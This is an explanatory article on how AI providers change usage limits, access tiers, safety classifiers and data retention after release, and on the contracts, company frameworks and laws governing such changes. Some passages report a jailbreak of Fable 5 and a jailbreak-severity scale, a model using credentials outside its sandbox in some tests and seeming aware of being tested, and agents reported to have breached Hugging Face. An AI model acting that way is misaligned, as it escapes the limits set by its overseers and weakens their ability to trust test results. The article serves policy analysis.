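# How far AI providers may change usage limits and access tiers after a model is released

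## What a provider can change after release

Most people use large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, by sending requests over the internet through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The company that runs the model, called its provider, owns or rents the computers that answer these requests, and the users never receive a copy of the model. Because every request passes through its computers, the provider keeps a good deal of control after release. It decides who may use the model, how much, for what purposes and with which safeguards, and it can change these decisions later.

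Providers changed their policies on all of these points in 2025 and 2026. Some changes were meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who might build cyberweapons or pathogens. Others rationed scarce computing power or made a more expensive subscription more attractive. The question of how freely a company should be able to make such changes on its own is fairly new for AI but old for electricity and insurance, where regulators in many places control how and when a company may change its prices.

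A provider can change usage limits and access tiers only for a model it keeps to itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that make a model work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without limits or filters. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents with released models, excludes such models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". It sorts the possible restrictions on models behind an interface into five groups: restrictions on particular users, on frequency of access, on capabilities or features, on uses, and shutdown.

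### How much and how fast

A usage limit restricts how much one account may use a model in a given period. Anthropic applies two to paid Claude plans, one that resets every five hours and one that resets weekly. Long conversations, more capable models and higher effort settings use up the allowance faster, so neither limit equals a fixed number of messages. A rate cap restricts how fast an account may send requests or consume tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. Providers use these terms loosely; Anthropic, for example, has called the five-hour limit a "rate limit".

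Heavy users notice a change in these limits first. If a provider halves a weekly limit, someone who asks a few questions a day may never notice, but a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight will notice by morning, because an agent works through a task in many steps and calls the model repeatedly. Rate caps matter more to businesses that build products on the API, and to their customers, who may not know which model they are using.

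Both kinds of ceiling are settings in the provider's systems, and a provider can change them within a day. In July 2025, subscribers to Anthropic's $200-a-month plan complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, was cutting them off after a handful of requests. Anthropic had not announced a change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*, so the evidence for it is users' reports. In May 2026, Anthropic rented a data centre from SpaceX and, on the day it announced the deal in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and raised its API rate caps. 9to5Google reported that the caps for Tier 1 API customers rose by 1,500% for input tokens per minute and 900% for output tokens.

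### Who gets which model

An access tier is a class of users who get a given model or a given set of safeguards. Many tiers depend on what the user pays. Claude Fable is a line of highly capable models that Anthropic opened to the general public in 2026. Subscribers to Anthropic's two most expensive individual plans may use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable at no extra cost, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan pay for it by usage. The Pro plan included Fable 5 during a promotion that ended on 19 July 2026.

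Other tiers depend on who the user is and what the work is for. OpenAI started one in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from an owner who wants to fix them or from an attacker, often in the same words. OpenAI therefore decided to consider the person as well as the request, and to relax its safeguards for people it had checked.

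By November 2026 this programme was called Daybreak and had two levels above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and it gives access to models that OpenAI built specifically for cybersecurity. A member's access also depends on the model, as this selection from OpenAI's help page shows.

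| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

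A provider can make an access tier less useful by releasing a new model and leaving it off the tier's list. For example, a Blue member who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol faces stricter safeguards, even though the member and the work are the same.

Access requires an application, which OpenAI does not approve automatically. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee admission, and a commercial agreement or purchase "alone does not guarantee access". OpenAI also extended the requirements for individuals to existing individual members. Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until someone switches them on.

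Customers can lose access much faster than they gain it. OpenAI runs automated monitoring on API models that it rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, and it may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company attaches an identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings, while a company without identifiers may lose access altogether. The restriction lasts seven days, and a customer who wants it lifted sooner has to contact support. OpenAI concedes that its monitoring will sometimes flag legitimate research.

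### Classifiers, fallback and stored data

Another control is the safety classifier, a smaller automated system between the user and the model that blocks or reroutes requests it scores as risky. The provider typically chooses the score at which the classifier acts. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and a harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. On Claude, the usual result is a fallback, in which the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model to answer.

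Anthropic describes how its classifiers move a conversation to a weaker model in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Businesses on the API get no fallback unless they set one up. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a blocked request even when the model produced no output. The charge is meant to make coordinated probing of its safeguards expensive, but it also applies to requests blocked by mistake.

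How a request is handled also depends on the model. A virology question that stays with Claude Opus 5 may fall back to another model if the same subscriber puts it to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer model is better at biology and has stricter classifiers. Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two sets of safeguards. The public gets Fable, and organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

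A provider can change a classifier's threshold quickly, but making the classifier more precise takes longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because otherwise it would have had to delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, took comments from experts, and retrained and tested the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most of the improvement was for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results, while professional biologists were still blocked.

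Providers can also start requiring customers to let them keep their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and responses be kept for 30 days. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse can be seen only by comparing requests over time and across accounts. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, many of them in regulated industries, and it also applies when the model is used through other companies' cloud platforms. Such a change may take effect on a single day, but a bank that cannot accept it needs time to find another supplier.

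Withdrawing access is the bluntest control because it affects every user. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was withdrawn before the models returned on 1 July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, connects the episode with US export controls. Withdrawal does more damage when more people depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much had been built on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that runs inside thousands of products.

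### Tightening, loosening and the reasons for them

A tightening is a change that reduces what some users can do with a model, and a loosening is a change that increases it. Both terms apply whatever the provider's motive, which could be safety, a shortage of computers, a pricing decision or a competitor's offer.

Some changes to limits have a single motive. Anthropic doubled its limits in May 2026 because it had more computing capacity. Its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, a commercial offer, raised weekly limits by 50% until a stated date, which was later extended. Other changes have mixed motives. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* reported that when Anthropic announced weekly limits in 2025, it cited both customers who ran Claude Code around the clock, which strained capacity, and customers who shared accounts or resold access, which broke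 the rules.

Competition is harder to separate from other motives, because a company has little reason to mention it. The 30-day storage rule was a safety measure, but Anthropic later listed it as a business risk, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced an offer without such storage. In November Anthropic began letting business customers keep the data on their own servers, subject to automated checks. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes this sequence. The new arrangement may well detect misuse as effectively as the old one, but Anthropic was under pressure from customers and a rival to find it.

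Fable 5 drew a sharper complaint because, at launch, it gave less effective help with requests about building frontier language models and did not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported objections from open-source researchers and from safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company apologised within days and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. Limiting such help might slow a dangerous race in AI research, but it also handicaps people who build competing models.

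On 30 October 2026, Anthropic made a seemingly smaller change that served several purposes. It renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts, but kept the price and weekly limit the same. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that most existing subscribers qualified automatically, while newer accounts could remain under the five-hour limit until they completed verification, a requirement Anthropic attributed to fraud and abuse.

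The change gives paying customers a better product at the same price. It is also a decision about capacity, because the weekly limit still caps total use but customers no longer have to spread it across the week. The exception for new accounts limits abuse, since someone who opens accounts with stolen cards can use only one five-hour allowance on each before the window resets. A verified customer, or an agent working for one, can now use the whole week's allowance in a single run. Anthropic's stated reason covers the exception for new accounts but not everything the change does, and a reviewer who relied on it alone would have missed this last effect.

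### Which limits bear on safety

The effect of a change is therefore a better guide than its stated motive to whether it deserves scrutiny. A limit is safety-relevant if changing it alters what a harmful user or a misbehaving agent could do. The threshold of a cybersecurity classifier clearly meets this test, but the name of a plan does not.

Usage limits and rate caps lie in between, and O'Brien and colleagues show why with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts allowed per hour because its users have asked for more. Agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, now run without a break. The technology spreads, and someone soon uses it to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again some months later. The case shows how a company can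 loosen a safety control without knowing it had one, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

Usage limits also matter when agents misbehave without being instructed to. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. At 3.1%, a hundred attempts would produce about three such acts and a thousand would produce about thirty, so a cap on attempts matters. The 3.1% rate does not apply to ordinary work, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and most of the tasks had no solution inside it, which raises the rate. However, the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier models, and it may behave differently without that suspicion.

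The test of effect also allows for a loosening that does not reduce safety. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocks would fall if the classifier had only stopped blocking harmless requests, which helps ordinary users but not attackers, or if it had become more lenient across the board, which helps both. An outsider who sees only the number of blocks cannot tell which has happened.

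If a change does bear on safety, the next questions are how fast the provider may make it, how much notice it owes the people affected, and how long the change may stand before it lapses or needs a new justification. Another question is who reviews the decision, and whether that reviewer should accept any reasonable explanation from the company or reconsider the decision from scratch.

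## What contracts, company frameworks and AI laws allow

### Contracts

In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic reserved the right to raise or lower capacity limits, and to change or withdraw access, at any time and without notice, though it said it would try to warn users before it stopped offering a service. Google's general terms of May 2024 also allowed it to change limits, but Google promised reasonable advance notice of material changes that hurt users, except in urgent cases such as abuse, legal demands or security problems.

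Under its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI promised users 30 days' notice before raising subscription prices or changing the terms in a way that materially harmed them. Usage limits usually appear on help pages, so OpenAI could lower them without giving this notice. It also promised refunds for prepaid services that it discontinued, but other payments were non-refundable unless the law required otherwise. A subscriber whose allowance fell by half mid-month could cancel before the next payment, but the terms gave her no right to a partial refund. Providers revise these documents often, and the version in force at the time governs any dispute.

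Providers sometimes give notice outside their terms. OpenAI gave existing individual members of its Daybreak cybersecurity programme until 1 October 2026 to meet new account-security conditions or lose access. It also announced that it will remove a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027. These dates help customers plan, but they appear on a help page that OpenAI can edit.

US courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, which usually limits how one side can use a contractual right to decide something later. Section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, requires a seller who has the right to set the price to do so in good faith. According to the official comment, a seller's posted price normally satisfies this duty. In *Shell Oil v. HRN* (2004), petrol station operators claimed that Shell had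 set its wholesale prices high to drive them out of business. The Texas Supreme Court sided with Shell because its posted prices were within the range that competitors charged and the operators had not shown that it discriminated between buyers.

An AI subscription is a service, so section 2-305 applies at most by analogy. By that analogy, a provider that cuts everyone's limit to roughly what its rivals offer would be fairly safe, even if its real aim was to sell a more expensive plan. The duty of good faith also rarely overrides an express term, such as a clause allowing changes at any time without notice.

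English courts look more closely at how a company reached its decision. *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) concerned a chief engineer who disappeared from a BP tanker. His contract denied death benefits if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. It held that a party with this kind of discretion must consider what is relevant, ignore what is not, and avoid a result that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. BP had failed because it had not looked for evidence strong enough to support a finding as improbable as suicide.

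The *Braganza* test requires a rational decision, not the best one, and sets no notice period or expiry date. English courts have also declined to apply such tests to simple contractual rights, such as a right to terminate, and a provider would probably argue that its right to change limits is one of these. That argument seems stronger for a cut that affects everyone than for a decision about one person, so a provider that shut out a security researcher without reading her explanation would be more open to challenge than one that lowered every subscriber's weekly limit.

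Consumer agencies ask whether customers got what the company had led them to expect. In October 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued AT&T Mobility for slowing the phones of customers on "unlimited" data plans, some of whom had used as little as two gigabytes in a month. The FTC alleged that AT&T had slowed service for at least 3.5 million customers, more than 25 million times in total. AT&T argued that phone companies were exempt from the FTC's authority. A federal appeals court panel agreed in 2016, but the full court reversed the decision in 2018. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million and agreed to prominently disclose any material restrictions when advertising the speed or amount of its data.

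AT&T could keep slowing customers' data if it clearly told them. The FTC's case also depended on the word "unlimited", a promise the FTC could compare with the actual service. AI plans are less specific. Anthropic's allowances, for example, do not equal a fixed number of messages, so a subscriber would struggle to prove that her allowance had shrunk, let alone that Anthropic had promised not to reduce it.

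EU consumer law comes closest to a rule about individual changes. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive (2019) covers changes to a continuing digital service that go beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised. A company may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it. The company must inform consumers clearly and may not charge them for the change. If the change harms their access or use more than slightly, the company must also give them reasonable advance notice, and they may leave within 30 days at no cost and recover what they prepaid for the remaining period. The directive protects consumers, so a business that has built a product on the API cannot rely on it.

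### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it promises if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. The leadership that receives the group's advice also appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

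This procedure covers a new or updated deployment only if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks. One of OpenAI's examples is a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), if the change means the old report no longer reasonably applies.

It is hard to tell whether raising a rate limit meets this definition. OpenAI lists rate limits, along with identity checks and gradual expansion to wider groups of users, among the measures that could support a claim that people with access will not cause severe harm. If a safeguards report relied on a rate limit, doubling that limit would weaken the report, so the change should go to the group. The same change could bypass the group, whatever its effect, if the report never mentioned the limit. The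 group rules on unclear cases only after someone notices that they are unclear.

The framework gives users no right to notice and sets no expiry date for changed safeguards. It has a fast track for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, in which the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. This track suits urgent changes that tighten safeguards. Changes that loosen them will rarely qualify, so in principle they should go through the slower ordinary process.

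OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguard requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

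The conditions prevent the most obvious race to the bottom, since OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker company's. But the minimum still depends on OpenAI's least careful competitor, and another release with even weaker safeguards would lower it again. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as existing risk grows, because one more lenient model adds little to it. And the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the competitor improves.

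Competitors can also influence the decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly only under the clause on competitors, so it could give weight to a competitor's lax safeguards in an ordinary review without announcing it.

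*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, raised a more basic objection. It judged the 2025 version better than its predecessor, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without a stated standard, a reviewer can hardly show that a safeguard loosened after release is no longer good enough.

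In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was revising the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the revision with Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

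Much of OpenAI's later work concerns the period before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out early guidelines for training and says that a framework to codify them is still in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review each time a model advances from research to internal use and then to outside customers. Changing the limits on a model that customers already have does not advance it to a new stage, so the change would not trigger this review. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than promising that they will be.

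Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version dates from February 2026, as voluntary, and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements (Anthropic, 2026). The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, so it is the one that mainly applies to a decision to open a cybersecurity tier more widely.

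Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports go to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. Independent outsiders may also review the reports. This schedule gives Anthropic a regular occasion to reconsider its safeguards, but if it loosened one just after a report, six months could pass before the next report covered the change.

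Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrates on release. Under its 2025 editions, a model that has reached a danger threshold needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. Google may then update the safeguards as it learns more. The framework does not give users a notice period for these updates.

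### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

Companies have no agreed way of deciding when a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, is serious enough to justify a sudden change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed a scale on 30 June, after US export controls had led the company to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The scale, which Anthropic was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

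| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Can significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many targets or methods of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already well known and available online |

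The scores would determine how Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to provide round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

The jailbreak behind the June dispute would have scored low on capability gain. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests found that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

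None of the four criteria measures that cost to ordinary users, so a company could apply the scale correctly and still restrict too much. The June proposal could help a company decide how urgently to tighten a safeguard, but it offered little guidance on loosening one and left open when to remove a countermeasure that is no longer needed. It also did not specify how to combine the scores. Anthropic called the scale a work in progress and expected it to change as partners commented.

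### AI laws

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the office can demand documents and evaluate models, with independent experts if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider does not need the office's permission to change a tier or limit, so these powers work mainly as a threat of later intervention.

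The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also requires signatories to keep an up-to-date model report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal compliance, says that OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

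For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A higher rate cap or a more lenient classifier changes what users can do with a model without changing its capabilities, so OpenAI could skip the update under the first exception even after substantially loosening its restrictions. The general duty would still apply if the looser restrictions undermined the explanation in the report, but OpenAI would have to recognise that they had.

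The Code sets a stricter deadline when a company deliberately changes the model itself. If the change triggers an update, the company must complete the update and the risk assessment behind it before offering the changed model. It is less clear whether this rule covers changes to a classifier or rate cap around the model. A company can argue that it has not changed the model, although the risk to the public may have changed just as much.

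California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change, so the public may learn of it up to a month after it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions to the company's compliance framework, and material revisions go to a board committee.

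The duty to publish also applies to the framework, not to each decision made under it. A company could admit a thousand new organisations to a cybersecurity tier without changing its framework. It would break the law only if the expansion violated a promise in the framework, which is harder to show when the promises are general. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

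ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The allegations ITPro describes concern the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's internal culture, not how far a company may change its customers' usage limits.

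New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it does not require developers to get approval to change a usage limit.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 covers models before their release, not later changes to their access tiers. According to RUSI, companies may voluntarily let the government preview certain models, defined by a classified threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's powers, whose legal basis is public. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. Officials may therefore learn about some cases where it tightens access, but it made no similar promise about loosening access.

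The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019) requires online marketplaces and app stores to give the businesses that sell through them at least 15 days' notice of new terms. They must also give reasons when they restrict or suspend a seller, and usually 30 days' notice before they end the service altogether. The regulation covers services that connect businesses with consumers, so it doesn't apply to a company that only sells access to its own model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation.

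### Whether any rule reaches a single change

The table compares what the main rules require when a provider changes a limit, tier or safeguard on a released model.

| Rule | Notice | Time limit on the change | Reason | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | Reasonable advance notice if the change harms consumers | None | A valid reason stated in the contract | Courts |
| *Braganza* test | None | None | A rational one | Courts |
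| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None to users | None | Safeguards keep severe risks low enough | Advisory group, leadership and board |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | None | A competitor's weaker safeguards | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report to the AI Office if the case for safety weakens | None, but a six-month check on top models | Why the risk is still acceptable | AI Office |
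| SB 53 | Within 30 days after a framework changes | None | Published with the new framework | Attorney general |
| June executive order | None | None | None | None after release |

Only the Digital Content Directive clearly covers an ordinary cut to one plan's usage limit, and it protects only consumers in the EU. Anyone concerned about looser limits must rely on the safety rules, which apply if the change undermines an earlier judgement about risk. The provider usually makes the first assessment of whether it does. None of these rules requires a temporary change to end if the provider does not justify keeping it.

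None of these protections fully covers decisions about who may enter a tier. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers for Daybreak, but its overview of the programme describes no appeal for rejected applicants. A rejected security firm could complain. In England it might also try a *Braganza* argument, but only if it had a contract giving OpenAI a discretion to exercise.

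Outside review of AI providers is growing, but it mostly addresses questions other than changes to usage limits. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Their findings could show that a safeguard is weak, but the announced work does not cover whether OpenAI gave customers fair notice or had good reasons when it changed a limit.

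Contracts, frameworks and laws show what a provider may do and what it has promised, but not how often it uses its powers or whether it keeps its promises. The FTC's case against AT&T needed both the word "unlimited" in the company's advertisements and the number of phones it was slowing, which the advertisements did not include. For AI providers, the comparable evidence is in dated announcements, changes to help pages and users' reports of what happened to their accounts.

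## The record of changes in 2025 and 2026

Announcements, saved copies of help pages and users' complaints show how fast providers changed access to their models, how much notice they gave and whether they later backed down. These sources cannot show how many attacks a restriction prevented, and they miss changes that users did not notice. Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose practices may not be typical of other providers.

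### Claude's limits before Fable 5

Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans on 28 August 2025, a month after announcing them. The five-hour limits already in force remained. AIChief's *Anthropic imposes weekly rate limits on Claude Code users* (2025) describes one weekly limit on overall use and another on Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans could buy more use beyond these limits at API prices.

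Anthropic gave no such warning in March 2026, when it made the five-hour allowance run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Users complained for days before an employee, Thariq Shihipar, explained the change in a thread on X. He estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, with Pro subscribers affected most (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The weekly limits stayed the same, so in principle users could do as much work each week by moving some of it to other hours. This did little to help users in Europe, where the restricted hours fall in the afternoon and early evening.

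The peak-hours reduction lasted until May, when Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centre, doubled the five-hour limits and removed the reduction for Pro and Max subscribers using Claude Code. On 13 May it raised weekly limits by 50% as a promotion. Users don't need notice of a higher limit, but those who start to rely on one need to know when it will end, and Anthropic kept changing that date.

### OpenAI widens its cyber programme

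OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks. Members approved for the highest of several new tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and told reporters that it was not yet offering the model to US government agencies.

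At the time, Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI presented its own programme as more open, and one of its researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But a company that approves applications one by one still decides which defenders get the best tools, even if it approves many more applicants than Anthropic did.

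In June, OpenAI released a more capable version of its cyber model and started a partner programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), approved security companies could use GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards in the products they sell. A vendor could use the model to protect hundreds of clients, so its reach extended beyond the organisations that OpenAI had vetted.

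### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The 30-day data-retention rule took effect the same day. Fable 5 launched with its hidden limit on help with building frontier language models.

Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in one paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics singled out the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group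 Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could target a narrower set of requests and catch very few harmless ones, which had allowed it to release the model sooner. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

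The trade-off was probably real, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. But hiding the safeguard also hid its mistakes. If it caught a researcher's harmless request, the researcher would have had no reason to complain and might have thought a deliberately weak answer was the best the model could do. In response to the protest, Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

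Critics could protest the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have struggled to detect a change that affected about three requests in ten thousand. Other providers may have made changes of this size that nobody has found.

### The export-control directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

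Most public information about the government's grounds comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It later identified the source as the report by Amazon researchers.

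Officials had some reason for caution. Anthropic had initially judged models of this class too dangerous for the public, and released Fable 5 only because it trusted the new safeguards. Then someone found a way past one of them. On the first day, officials could not be sure what more skilled users could do with the technique, and a foreign government that learned of it could have started using it immediately.

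Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, so recalling a model over one of them would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

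Anthropic's later tests on weaker models supported its view of this jailbreak. The company ran those tests itself, but government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined Fable 5's safeguards. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, testing first might have avoided the withdrawal, though the model would have stayed available during the tests.

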